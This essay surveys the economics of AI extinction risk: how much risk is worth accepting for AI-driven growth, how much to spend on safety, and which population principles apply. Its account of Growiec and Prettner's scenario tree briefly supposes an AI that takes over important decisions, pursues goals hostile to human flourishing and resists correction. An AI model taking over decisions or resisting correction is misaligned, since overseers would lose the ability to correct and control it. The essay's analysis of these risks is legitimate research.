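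### Why unlimited wealth is worth so little

Jones's second model spreads growth over time and makes extinction a one-off risk at the moment society adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. Welfare is the discounted sum of everyone's utility, and the discount rate net of births is 1%, so with deaths included the future shrinks in value by 2% a year. Jones then calculates the largest one-off risk that society should accept:

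| η | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

The second column shows the effect of the ceiling most clearly. When η is 2, life at the ceiling gives 7 units of utility a year, so at a 2% discount rate the whole future is worth 7/0.02, or 350. Without AI the future is worth 325, because ordinary growth would bring people most of the way to the ceiling anyway. Even immediate infinite wealth adds only 25. If it comes with a risk p, society should accept it when (1 − p) × 350 is more than 325, which means p can be no more than 7.1%.

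When η is 1 or less, utility has no upper bound, and society should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. Jones finds this fanaticism about gains unappealing, and it is the counterpart of the dismal theorem's fanaticism about losses. Economists who bounded utility in response to Weitzman mostly argued that policymakers should not let catastrophe dominate every decision. For AI, an upper bound on utility instead favors caution, because it prevents the promise of vast wealth from outweighing the danger.

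The ceiling on utility guarantees that some risks are too high to accept, but the cutoff still depends on the VSL. With η at 2 and unlimited consumption, the largest acceptable risk is 1/(2 + 2v), where v is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. This is about 17% with the British VSL (v of 2), 7% with Jones's and 2% with a λ of 1,000 (v of 25).

### Longer lives get around the ceiling

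The last two columns of the table show much higher acceptable risks. Jones assumes there that an AI capable of such growth would also advance medicine enough to halve the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. With η at 2, the acceptable risk then rises from 4.9% to 29%. Longer lives account for nearly all of the 29%, since the same formula would still give 26% if AI halved the death rate and left growth at 2%.

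Bounded utility limits how good a single year can be but not how many good years there are, so extra years don't have diminishing returns in the way extra consumption does. Jones describes lower mortality and extinction risk as being in the same units, since both change the chance of being alive.

Lower discounting widens the gap between the risk that is acceptable when AI only raises consumption and the risk that is acceptable when it also reduces mortality. Jones lowers the discount rate net of births from 1% to −0.45%, which gives the future much more weight. With unlimited consumption, η at 2 and no change in mortality, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because there is more to lose. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%. The total discount rate is then 0.05% with AI and 0.55% without it, which makes the future with AI about eleven times as valuable,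 so a one-in-eleven chance of that future is as good as the future without AI. Part of the added value comes from the larger population that results when fewer people die, and that part depends on whether extra people count as a gain.

These cutoffs apply to a choice between adopting AI now and never adopting it. Jones notes that waiting may be better if safety research can lower the risk, and with his numbers it is clearly better. If η is 2 and AI brings 10% growth, halves the death rate and carries a 20% extinction risk, which is below the 29% cutoff, adopting it now is worth about 366 units. Waiting ten years is worth about 394 if the delay halves the risk. The case for accepting large risks in return for longer lives is therefore strong only if delay would do little to reduce those risks.

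Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. He acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, and that accounting for this view would lower the acceptable risks.

### How much to spend

The earlier model takes the risk as given. In a second paper, *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that society will build AI and asks how much it should pay to make it safer. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans lost nearly 4% of GDP by limiting their activity in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount.

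His baseline has a one-off extinction risk of 1% after ten years. Money can remove at most half of it, and spending one full year's GDP removes half of that half. If k is the total amount spent, in years of GDP, the remaining risk is

0.5% + 0.5% × 2^(−k)

The VSL is $10 million, or 180 years of consumption at $56,000 a year. Jones reduces this to about 120 years of consumption, because people will be ten years older when the risk arrives and because he discounts the future by 1% a year. He sets η at 2 and gives no weight to future generations.

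The best policy in this baseline is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. The best share falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is only 0.5%, or if the VSL is cut to $5 million. It stays above 5% whenever Jones changes a single assumption.

He then runs 10 million simulations, drawing the inputs at random from wide ranges. The extinction risk, for example, is anywhere from 0 to 2%, and the share that money can remove is anywhere from none to all of it. The results are:

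| | Selfish baseline | Future generations count modestly | Risk of up to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of GDP | 8.1% | 18.4% | 20.7% |
| Runs with at least 1% of GDP | 65% | 84% | 87% |
| Runs with no spending | 33% | 15% | 13% |

The best budget is zero in the runs where the risk is small and money does little to reduce it. In the baseline, cutting either the share of the risk that can be removed or the effectiveness of spending to a fifth makes the best budget zero.

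The curvature of utility hardly matters here. In Jones's baseline equation, the best share to spend is 18% when η is 1, where utility has no ceiling, and 14% when η is 3. Halving the VSL has a much larger effect. A ceiling on utility would limit the value of AI's benefits, but those don't affect the choice because society gets them whether or not it spends the money.

But the shares are hard to reconcile with the VSL behind them. Spending 15.8% for ten years costs about 1.6 years of consumption, or $88,000 per person. By Jones's formula, this spending lowers the extinction risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million per life, that reduction of 0.33 percentage points is worth $33,000 to each person, less than half of what they would pay for it.

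The cause seems to be a mismatch of units in the January 2025 draft, which Jones labelled preliminary. When he calculates how much safety the money buys, he counts ten years of spending, but he sets it against the loss of utility from only one year of reduced consumption. If the same equation counts the sacrifice in all ten years, the first dollar of spending in his baseline returns about 42 cents, and the best budget is zero. The other inputs unchanged, the results are then:

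| Extinction risk over ten years | Best share of GDP, cost counted for one year | Best share, cost counted for ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0 |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| 3% | – | 2.7% |
| 5% | – | 8.3% |
| 10% | – | 15.8% |

By a rough calculation, only about one in six of the selfish simulations would then justify any spending, compared with two thirds in the draft. So the claim that purely selfish people should spend at least 1% of GDP in most cases doesn't hold for risks of 0 to 2%, though it does above about 2.6%. It also holds for a 1% risk if people give some weight to future generations. Weighting them as modestly as Jones does in his second set of simulations triples the value of survival and makes the best share of GDP to spend 2.7%.

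None of this changes his broader argument that ordinary safety policy already implies large payments. He multiplies a 1% risk by $10 million and gets $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. That figure is for removing the whole risk, so whether to spend the money depends on how much of the risk it would remove, which nobody knows.

### A tree of AI scenarios

Jones gives extinction a single moment at which it can happen. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, allow it to come later. They describe the future as a series of forks. AI that outperforms people at every economically valuable task arrives with probability p₁, and it takes over the important decisions with probability p₂. Its goals then conflict with human flourishing with probability p₃. If they don't conflict at first, they may still go wrong later because the AI resists correction,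 which has probability p₄. The total probability of doom is

p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If all four are 50%, the total is 19%. In the good outcome, which Growiec and Prettner call cornucopia, an AI takes over, shares human goals and accepts correction. The economy then grows as fast as people can build computers and robots, perhaps 20% to 30% a year. If no AI takes over, human decisions slow the economy down, and Growiec and Prettner assume it grows by 1.75% a year.

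An AI might cause extinction by ignoring people or by neglecting something they need, such as fresh water. It might produce something lethal. The side effects of growth might build up, or the AI might stop working once the world can no longer function without it. Growiec and Prettner offer their values for p₁ to p₄ only as illustrations, since nobody has asked experts for them.

In their main case, η is 1.5, growth is 30% and the discount rate is 3%. A planner who acts for everyone would build the AI only if the risk of immediate extinction were below 0.28%. The planner would accept certain but delayed extinction only if it came at least 196 years after the takeover, since at a 3% discount rate everything after that counts for less than 0.3% of the total. With log utility, 42 years would be enough. If the yearly risk of extinction rises in step with the logarithm of consumption, the planner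 never builds the AI.

Both papers have a ceiling on utility, but these thresholds are far stricter than Jones's because Growiec and Prettner don't take the value of life from the VSL. Instead, they measure consumption as a multiple of the subsistence level, where they set utility to zero. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times as much as they need to survive, so someone with $47,000 a year could live on $1 a year. With η above 1, a person that far above subsistence has almost reached the ceiling. At η of 1.5, today's utility is 99.5% of the maximum, and a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption. The implied VSL is around $800 million.

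Replacing their value of a year of life with Jones's figure of 6 gives very different thresholds, with the same growth and discount rates:

| η | Value of a year of life in Growiec and Prettner (years of consumption) | Largest acceptable risk | Largest acceptable risk with a value of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 8% |

So the finding that AI must be almost completely safe depends on a value of life far above any estimate from people's behaviour. The ceiling on utility still matters, since the acceptable risk in the last column also falls as η rises. But with an ordinary VSL it falls to 8% rather than one in 87,000.

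Growiec and Prettner also calculate the share of consumption that people in cornucopia would give up, every year for ever, to remove a risk entirely. They use log utility, which has no ceiling, and say that with η above 1 the answer would be nearly everything. With 30% growth and a discount rate of 3%, people would give up:

- 87.5% to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction
- 25% to remove a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance fifty years later
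- 1% to remove a yearly extinction risk that never exceeds one in a million

For the smallest risk, the share is 0.2% when growth and the discount rate are both 5%, but 86% when growth is 40% and the discount rate is 0.2%. For the pair of 1% risks, which they associate with the AI scientist Yann LeCun's low estimate, the share is above 10% in every case they consider.

Even the largest shares are less drastic than they sound, because at 30% growth consumption doubles every 2.3 years. Someone who gives up 87.5% of their consumption falls to an eighth of today's level at first, but returns to today's level in about seven years and stays about seven years behind where they would have been. This rapid growth is part of why people in the model are willing to pay so much.

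From these results, Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world invests far too little in AI safety. They cite spending of about $50 million in 2020 and about 400 people working on AI alignment in 2022, figures that have surely grown. But willingness to pay to remove a risk completely doesn't by itself determine how much to spend, because that also depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. Jones's paper does include an assumption about effectiveness, and its optimal budgets fall to zero when that assumption is pessimistic.

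### Does growth eventually pay for safety?

Jones compares a risky future with a safe one without AI, as do Growiec and Prettner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, question whether standing still is safe. If the world already has nuclear weapons and can engineer diseases, stopping technological development leaves it facing those dangers every year, and eventually one will lead to disaster. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The yearly danger might be lower, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

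In their first model, the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology. Faster progress means spending less time at each dangerous level, so it can't raise the total risk. If the danger never fades, extinction is certain however fast technology advances.

The second model explains why the danger might fade. Technology A sets the most that people could consume, and society chooses the fraction x that it actually consumes. The yearly risk is proportional to A^α × x^β, with β larger than both α and 1, so cutting x makes the world safer. While people are poor, they consume everything, and the risk rises as technology improves. Once they are richer, extra consumption matters less because utility is curved, and the future is worth more, so they give up a growing share of consumption for safety. The risk therefore rises and then falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk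 Kuznets curve, after a pattern economists have proposed for inequality and pollution.

For example, let α be 1, β be 2 and η be 2. In the later stage, each eightfold improvement in technology doubles consumption, halves the yearly risk, and cuts the share of potential consumption that people actually consume to a quarter of its previous level. If the yearly risk is 0.1% when this stage begins, the total risk from then on is about 14% if technology improves by 2% a year and about 7% if it improves by 4%. With log utility, the yearly risk would still fall, but so slowly that extinction would eventually be certain.

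So a ceiling on utility supports caution in a second way, since people in a rich society are near the ceiling and lose little by giving up consumption for safety. But here it also favours faster growth, which brings people near the ceiling sooner. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) criticise models in which stagnation is perfectly safe, and conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may be high.

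This is a weak argument for developing AI faster. The first model's result applies to a balanced acceleration of all technologies, including protective ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which speeding up only the dangerous technologies reduces the chance of survival to zero. They also distinguish the risk of being in a dangerous state from the risk of each new step. If every new system is an experiment with its own chance of disaster, going faster brings the experiments forward without making them safer. Jones's one-off risk is of this kind, and so is much of what people fear from the first AI that exceeds human abilities. The second model's result also depends on a government setting x well. It supports the claim that wealth could make people willing to pay for safety more strongly than the claim that they would pay in time.

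### The numbers that nobody has measured

All these results depend on how well safety spending works, or assume that it works perfectly. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines uncertainty about how well it works. In the model, an AI company divides its computing power between serving customers, making AI more capable and safety research. A regulator wants to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe at close to 1% and delay development by no more than twelve months, so that a rival doesn't catch up. Gan asks how productive safety research has to be to meet both limits.

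He uses judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that puts the chance of catastrophe at 75% if development runs at full speed for 18 months. The risk from the most capable system would then have to be cut to about 1/57 of its level without protection. If safety research is as productive as the group's judgments imply, this takes at least 17 months with all computing power devoted to safety. The deadline allows 30 months in total, so the regulator can't keep both promises if safety research is less than about 57% as productive as that.

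When safety research is productive enough, reducing the risk causes customers only a modest loss. A company could do only safety research at first and then follow the full-speed development path, reaching every milestone the same number of months late. Because its computing power would have grown by then, development would take a smaller share of it and leave more for safety research. In the least productive case where Gan shows this to work, the catastrophe risk falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. At the fitted productivity, they lose 4.1%.

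Gan doesn't convert the risk into a welfare loss, and doing so would add little with these numbers. If catastrophe were as bad as death, a fall of 67 percentage points would be worth 67 years of consumption with λ at 100, and even with λ at 10 the cost would be small by comparison. Neither the bound on utility nor the VSL matters when the risk is this high and the remedy this cheap. The result depends mainly on the AI Futures Project's 75% figure, which is a judgment about one scenario. The VSL also doesn't directly apply, because the catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control.

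A society that expects to face many threats has less future to protect, so it gains less from removing one of them. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) models this by treating extinction risk as a source of discounting, as economists already do with individual death. If people discount the future by 2% a year and then learn that other threats carry a 2% yearly chance of extinction, the future is worth half as much to them, and so is preventing an AI catastrophe. A high estimate of total risk can therefore lower willingness to pay, although multiplying a probability by λ might suggest the opposite.

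The models also assume a single planner who cares about everyone, while in reality competing companies and governments make the decisions. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two rivals racing to build AI. A planner would count the loss from ruin to both sides, but each rival counts only its own. The side that worries most about catastrophe and trusts the other's safeguards least has the strongest incentive to race. So making a company's leaders more afraid of extinction, which is equivalent to raising λ in the planner's calculation, may lead them to go faster.

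### A government economist uses the models

In his May 2026 lecture, published by the Australian Treasury, Andrew Leigh used this literature to argue that economists should take extinction seriously. He cited Jones for the claim that spending 1% of GDP a year could be justified even if future generations are given no value, and gave "above 8 per cent" as the baseline result. That figure matches the average of Jones's simulations, whereas the single baseline calculation gives 15.8%. He concluded from Growiec and Prettner that a technology with a large probable benefit and a small chance of extinction is not obviously good for society. He compared it to a bridge that halves the journey time but has a tiny chance of collapsing under everyone on it.

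Leigh used the models to show that the stakes are large by ordinary economic standards, but he did not recommend a budget. He then explained why governments and companies would spend too little anyway. Each country has a reason to leave the cost of protection to others, as with asteroids. Companies profit from making AI more capable, while much of the benefit of making it safer goes to their rivals and to later generations. This argument doesn't depend on a particular λ or a ceiling on utility. It requires only that the loss is large and that the people who decide don't bear all of it.

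The 1% claim is less secure. If the cost is counted every year, it requires either a ten-year extinction risk of about 2.6% or some concern for people not yet born. Leigh defends that concern by pointing out that, at a discount rate of 5% a year, one life in the time of Christopher Columbus would be worth more than the lives of all 8 billion people alive today. He doubts many people would accept that.

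## Does a bound on each person's utility also bound the loss of future people?

A bound on utility limits how much each person can lose, but not how many people there are. Suppose no life can be worth more than 100 units. The 8 billion people alive today can then lose at most 800 billion units. If humanity would otherwise last another million years, with 10 billion births a century, extinction also prevents 100 trillion lives worth up to 10,000 trillion units, which is 12,500 times the maximum loss to people alive today.

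People who agree about how bad death is can still disagree about whether it is a loss if future people are never born. They disagree about population principles, the rules for comparing outcomes with different numbers of people.

### The average utility of nobody

Weitzman's model does not include population. Millner points out that it can cover changes in population only if U(c) stands for the average utility of whoever is alive, and that Weitzman's critics make the same assumption without stating it. The assumption does little harm when a policy barely changes who exists. But after extinction there is nobody to average over. Setting consumption to zero doesn't help, because U(0) is the utility of a living person who consumes nothing.

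Average utility also gives strange rankings when people survive. An outcome with one person at a utility of 10 has a higher average than an outcome with two people at 9 each. If a person with a utility of 0 is added to both outcomes, the averages become 5 and 6, so the ranking reverses because of someone the choice doesn't affect. Millner adds that if everyone is miserable, creating another miserable person can count as an improvement if that person suffers less than the average.

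He compares principles by their critical level, the utility at which an extra person's existence makes society neither better nor worse. Under average utilitarianism, the critical level is the current average. Under total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's utility and which Nordhaus uses in DICE, it is zero, the point at which a life is only just worth living. Millner prefers critical-level utilitarianism, which the philosopher John Broome also defends. Its critical level is a fixed positive number α, and the welfare of N people with average utility Ū is

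N × (Ū − α)

A further option is to count only people who already exist, as Jones does in his selfish baseline.

This example applies all these principles to extinction. Suppose 100 billion people have been born so far, with an average lifetime utility of 150, and each of the 8 billion now alive would lose 100 units of utility by dying today. If humanity survives, another 100 billion people will be born. The critical level is 50.

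| Principle | Effect of extinction if future lives are worth 200 | Effect if future lives are worth 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Only existing people count | loss of 800 billion | loss of 800 billion |
| Total | loss of 20,800 billion | loss of 4,800 billion |
| Critical level | loss of 15,800 billion | gain of 200 billion |
| Average of everyone ever born | average falls from 175 to 142 | average rises from 95 to 142 |

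Future people have lives worth living in both columns. But in the last column, extinction counts as an improvement under two of the principles, because the lives it prevents would have been worse than earlier lives or below the critical level.

Millner knows that critical-level utilitarianism has this kind of drawback. With α at 10, a hundred people with a utility of 5 have a total of −500, and ten people with a utility of −5 have a total of −150, so ten people with bad lives rank above a hundred with lives worth living. He accepts this because he thinks the alternatives have worse flaws. Total utilitarianism leads to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living ranks above any population with excellent lives. The view that only existing people count gives no reason to object if everyone alive today decided to have no children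 and humanity died out in about a century.

### Why fewer survivors make a catastrophe count for less

Millner also asks what happens to the dismal theorem under critical-level utilitarianism. Let N(c) be the number of people he expects to be alive when consumption per person is c. The future's contribution to welfare is then the expected value of

N(c) × (Ū(c) − α)

People can't live on nothing, so N(c) must approach zero as c does. Deep poverty therefore counts for less than it does when only the average matters. If utility falls like c^(1−η) and population shrinks like c^θ, expected welfare is finite whenever

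θ > η − 1

With η at 2, population has to fall by a larger proportion than consumption. Suppose consumption falls to a hundredth of today's, so that utility is −100. If θ is 2, one person in 10,000 survives and the product of population and utility is −0.01. If θ is 0.5, a tenth of the population survives and the product is −10, and it becomes more negative as consumption falls further. Millner thinks an exponential fall in population is very likely, which would satisfy the condition for any η. But he says that only a bound on utility guarantees a finite answer for every possible risk.

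The dampening comes from N(c), not from α, since total utilitarianism, where α is zero, has the same N(c) and the same condition. A positive α makes each survivor's life count for slightly less.

Once population enters the formula, the zero point of utility matters. CRRA utility with η at 2 is −1/C, which is negative at every level of consumption, while an empty world has a total utility of zero. Taken literally, the formula implies that extinction is better than even a prosperous society. This is why Weitzman and Jones add a constant to the utility function.

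In Millner's model, bounded utility is enough because there is only one future period with a limited number of people in it. Over an endless future, the sum can be infinite even if every person's utility is bounded. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, give the condition for a finite sum. Let M be the chance of extinction in each period, n the growth rate of the population and k a weight between 0 (only average utility matters) and 1 (total utility matters). The sum is finite only if

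(1 − M) × (1 + n)^k < 1

If the risk of extinction is 0.1% a year and the population grows by 1% a year, total welfare is infinite unless k is below about 0.1. Growiec and Prettner expect other reasons for discounting to prevent this in practice, and no population can grow by 1% a year forever. Still, population growth can bring back the infinity that Weitzman's critics removed by changing the utility function.

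Without population growth, the risk of extinction is enough to keep the expected value of the future finite. Growiec and Prettner show that a family can insure itself against individual deaths by having children, but not against extinction. If each person has a 1% chance of dying each year and humanity has a 0.1% chance of going extinct, the future is worth about 91 years of present utility to someone who cares only about themselves. It is worth 1,000 years to someone who cares equally about all their descendants, if births replace deaths.

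### The arithmetic of a risky future

The philosopher David Thorstad uses this effect against the claim that preventing extinction is astronomically valuable. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, starts from a model by the philosopher Toby Ord in which every century is worth v and carries the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

v × (1 − r)/r

which is close to v/r when r is small. At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth 4 centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

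Suppose a policy cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and changes nothing afterwards. It raises the chance of getting through the century by f × r. Getting through is worth this century plus the future beyond it, which comes to v/r. Multiplying the two gives

f × v

The r cancels, so halving the risk is worth half a century's value, 0.5v, whether the risk is 20% or 2%. Removing all of this century's risk can't be worth more than v. If policies instead lower the risk by a fixed number of percentage points, they are worth less when the risk is higher, since one point is worth 0.05v at 20% and 0.5v at 2%. So people who think the danger is very high have less reason to call preventing it overwhelmingly important.

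In this model, high risk limits the expected number of future people, which bounded utility could not do. At a 20% risk per century, extinction would remove an expected five centuries of human welfare. People alive today have perhaps forty years left on average, so counting future people makes the loss about twelve times as large, far less than 12,500 times.

Thorstad also lets centuries become more valuable over time. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth:

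| Risk per century | Value grows in proportion to time | Value grows with the square of time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5v | 4.5v |
| 2% | 5v | 495v |
| 0.2% | 50v | 49,950v |

When utility has a ceiling, as in Jones's model with η = 2, people near it gain little from higher consumption, so nearly all of this growth would have to come from more people or longer lives.

Lasting reductions in risk also don't help much when the risk is high. If the risk starts at 20% per century, cutting it by a tenth in every century is worth only five-ninths of v, and cutting it by nine-tenths is worth 45v.

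### What if the danger passes?

The value of preventing extinction can still be enormous if the risk is high now and later falls to a very low level. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan. With a risk of 20% per century during the dangerous period, *High risk, low reward* gives these values for cutting this century's risk by a tenth:

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
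|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

The dangerous period has to be short, or humanity probably won't survive it, and the risk afterward has to be tiny.

Thorstad doubts that both will hold. Some writers expect humanity to become wiser or more united. But China and India each already contain more than 15% of the world's population, so uniting the world would multiply the number of people their governments care about by less than seven. Thorstad allows for a factor of up to twenty and thinks safety would need far more. He gives more weight to Aschenbrenner's argument that rich societies will buy safety, but objects that new technology causes most of the danger, that safety research can itself be dangerous, and that governments may not spend what they should. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's later model answers part of this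 by making risk depend on technology, but it still assumes a government that chooses well.

He leaves out the argument that matters most here, which is that AI itself might end the dangerous period, for instance if a single powerful system managed all other risks. He mentions it in a footnote but says the question is too large for one paper. In the comments on Harris's *Summary* (2023) of the paper, Larks objected that AI is the main reason most people believe in a time of perils. Wei Dai argued that an advanced civilisation could defend itself against every known threat, so a permanent risk of 10% per century would require some danger that has no defence. He put the chance that such a danger exists at perhaps 20%. titotal thought it wishful thinking to expect AI to reduce all risks almost to zero for ever, and calculated that an AI that permanently halved the risk from 20% to 10% would raise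 the value of the future only from 4v to 9v.

The online essay *Extinction risk and longtermism* argues that a constant risk is the wrong model for AI, because the arrival of superhuman AI may be a one-off danger. If this is the only dangerous century and the later risk is r′ per century, lowering this century's extinction risk by d is worth d × v/r′. Cutting a 20% risk to 18% is then worth 20v if the later risk is 0.1%, and 200v if it is 0.01%. The current risk no longer cancels out of the formula, so a higher estimate of the danger doesn't make prevention less valuable.

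The essay's other main point is that nobody knows the risk. The Stern Review, a British government report on climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, which leaves less than one chance in 22,000 that humanity lasts 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought this rate at least ten times too high. If 0.1% and 0.01% are equally credible, the chance of lasting 10,000 years is about 18%, nearly all of it from the lower rate. The essay also gives a 5% to 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival, which it presents as a subjective judgment.

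Suppose there is a 5% chance that the risk falls to 0.01% per century after this century and a 95% chance that it stays at 20%. Cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% is then worth about 10v, a hundred times what it is worth in the constant-risk model, and 99% of that value comes from the unlikely long future. Weitzman's problem returns here because the answer depends on the length of the longest plausible future and how likely it is, and data can hardly settle either.

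This limits the force of Thorstad's argument against AI safety. He shows that a high and permanent risk makes the future small, but long futures still matter a lot to someone who is 95% sure that the risk is permanent. His argument about how much safety a long future requires is stronger. *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2024) argues that common calculations overstate the value of prevention, and an online *Summary* of the paper gives an example. To cut the total risk by even one in a hundred million over the time before the Earth becomes less habitable, the risk must be about one in a million per century. Many of the people making these calculations put this century's risk at 15% to 20%. A small improvement this century therefore leads to a very long future only if later generations, or the AI they build, achieve almost perfect safety.

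### What governments should spend for people alive today

Governments may not need to settle these questions to justify spending much more on preventing catastrophes. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost–benefit analysis already supports this, even if future generations count for nothing. They consider catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people and use Ord's estimates of the risk over the next century, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Together these give a risk of about 1.85% per decade, so the average American has roughly a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years.

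They list measures against all three dangers that they expect to cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade, and assume that these lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The benefit follows in a few steps:

- A catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so each American's risk of death falls by at least 0.055 points.
- Across 330 million Americans, this saves about 181,500 lives on average.
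- At $7 million per life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, the highest rate they consider, the benefit is $646 billion.

Americans already alive would gain about 80% of the years of life saved, so their share of the benefit is $517 billion, which still exceeds the cost. The benefit is more than twenty times the cost with the department's central value of $11.8 million, a discount rate of 3% and a reduction of 0.5 points, which they consider a better estimate.

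The calculation avoids the main difficulty with applying the value of a statistical life (VSL) to extinction, because each person's risk falls by so little that multiplying the reduction by the VSL overstates willingness to pay only slightly. The $400 billion comes to about $1,200 per American. The weak point is the estimate that the measures would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine many worlds that fit what people know about this one. They judge that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of those worlds. This is an intuition, though a modest one, since it amounts to removing about a twentieth of the risk.

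The figures also provide little information about AI in particular. Most of the $400 billion would go to preventing pandemics, and at most $10 billion to AI safety and governance. But by the same conservative method, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by about 1.5 in 100,000.

Shulman and Thornley also explain why they don't rely on future generations. If the non-existence of future people is an overwhelming loss, governments should impose extreme sacrifices on people today for tiny reductions in risk, which no democracy would accept. Suppose that in the earlier payment formula η is 2, λ is 100 for the people now alive, and counting future people makes the loss a thousand times larger. Society should then give up 91% of its consumption every year for ten years to lower the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. This calculation works even if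 each person's utility has both a floor and a ceiling.

They expect a policy based on cost–benefit analysis to reduce existential risk by almost as much as one that gives overwhelming weight to the future. People who care about distant generations could still persuade others to pay for projects that mainly benefit those generations, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild, but this spending would depend on what people today are willing to give.

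### Climate models that include extinction

Some climate economists have put extinction into their models directly, which forces them to choose a population principle. Méjean, Pottier and colleagues (2017), in *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change*, assume that each policy leads to its own path of consumption and its own chance of extinction in each period. If N people ever live, they measure welfare as

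N^(β−1) × the sum over everyone of [u(c) − u(c̄)]

Here u is CRRA utility and c̄ is the consumption at which an extra life starts to add value. The formula is a total with a critical level when β is 1 and an average when β is 0. It has no discount for impatience, so future generations count for less only because they may never exist or because β is below 1.

Extinction risk influenced the preferred policy more than ordinary climate damage did. A stronger preference for large populations usually favoured the most ambitious climate policy. A lower η also favoured it in most cases, but in some a higher η did. This is because a higher η reduces both the value of extra lives and the utility lost by protecting them, and either can fall faster. For someone who consumes 20 times c̄, raising η from 1 to 2 reduces utility above the critical level from 3.0 to 0.95, and reduces the utility lost by giving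 up 1% of consumption from 0.01 to 0.0005.

Méjean and colleagues compare their measure of the value of avoiding extinction with the value of a statistical life, since both are rates of exchange between consumption and risk. They stress that the reasons for paying differ, because personal safety extends a life that already exists, while avoiding extinction also adds people who would otherwise never exist. Evidence from wages relates only to personal safety.

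### A ceiling on the total

All these approaches leave the sum over people unlimited. A stronger move is to put a ceiling on the value of the whole future. Bommier, Lanz and Zuber (2014), in *Models-as-Usual for Unusual Risks?*, use a function that does this, although their purpose is to represent aversion to risk. Let X be society's utility added up over all the years before a collapse. The usual approach takes the expected value of X, discounted for impatience. Their alternative has no impatience and takes the expected value of

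(1 − e^(−εX)) / ε

where ε measures aversion to risk about the total. When X is small, this is nearly equal to X. As X grows, it approaches a ceiling of 1/ε.

Both models are set up to describe the same economy when nobody can influence the risk of collapse. When greenhouse gases raise that risk, the recommended climate policy is much stricter in the model with the ceiling, about as strict as it would be in the usual model if the risk of collapse were 100 times higher.

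A simplified case shows how a ceiling can lead to more caution. Suppose utility is 1 every year and the chance of extinction is μ a year. In the usual model, with impatience at rate δ, avoiding immediate extinction is worth 1/(μ + δ) years of present utility. With the ceiling, the expected value of the future is 1/(μ + ε), which is lower than the 1/μ it would be with neither a ceiling nor impatience. But an extra unit of utility this year is now worth only μ/(μ + ε), because in the many futures that last a long time the total ends up near the ceiling anyway. Dividing the value of the future by the value of that extra unit gives 1/μ years of present utility. With μ at 0.01% and δ at 1%, avoiding immediate extinction is worth 99 years of present utility in the usual model and 10,000 in the model with the ceiling.

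1/μ is exactly what society would pay per unit of risk if it added up all future utility with no ceiling and no impatience. The ceiling lowers the value of survival and the utility lost through present sacrifices in the same proportion. This holds for small sacrifices and small changes in immediate risk.

### What the ceiling buys

The ceiling matters when a possible gain is vast but very unlikely. In the opening example, with 100 trillion possible lives, lowering extinction risk by one in a billion would be as valuable as saving 100,000 lives. Taken further, this reasoning leads to fanaticism, and bounding each person's utility doesn't prevent it. Chichilnisky's result that bounded utility makes sufficiently improbable events irrelevant applies only if society's utility as a whole is bounded.

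Suppose the ceiling on the total equals 100 centuries at today's level of welfare. A one-in-a-million chance of an endless future is then worth at most a ten-thousandth of a century, or about four days, so a government can reasonably ignore it.

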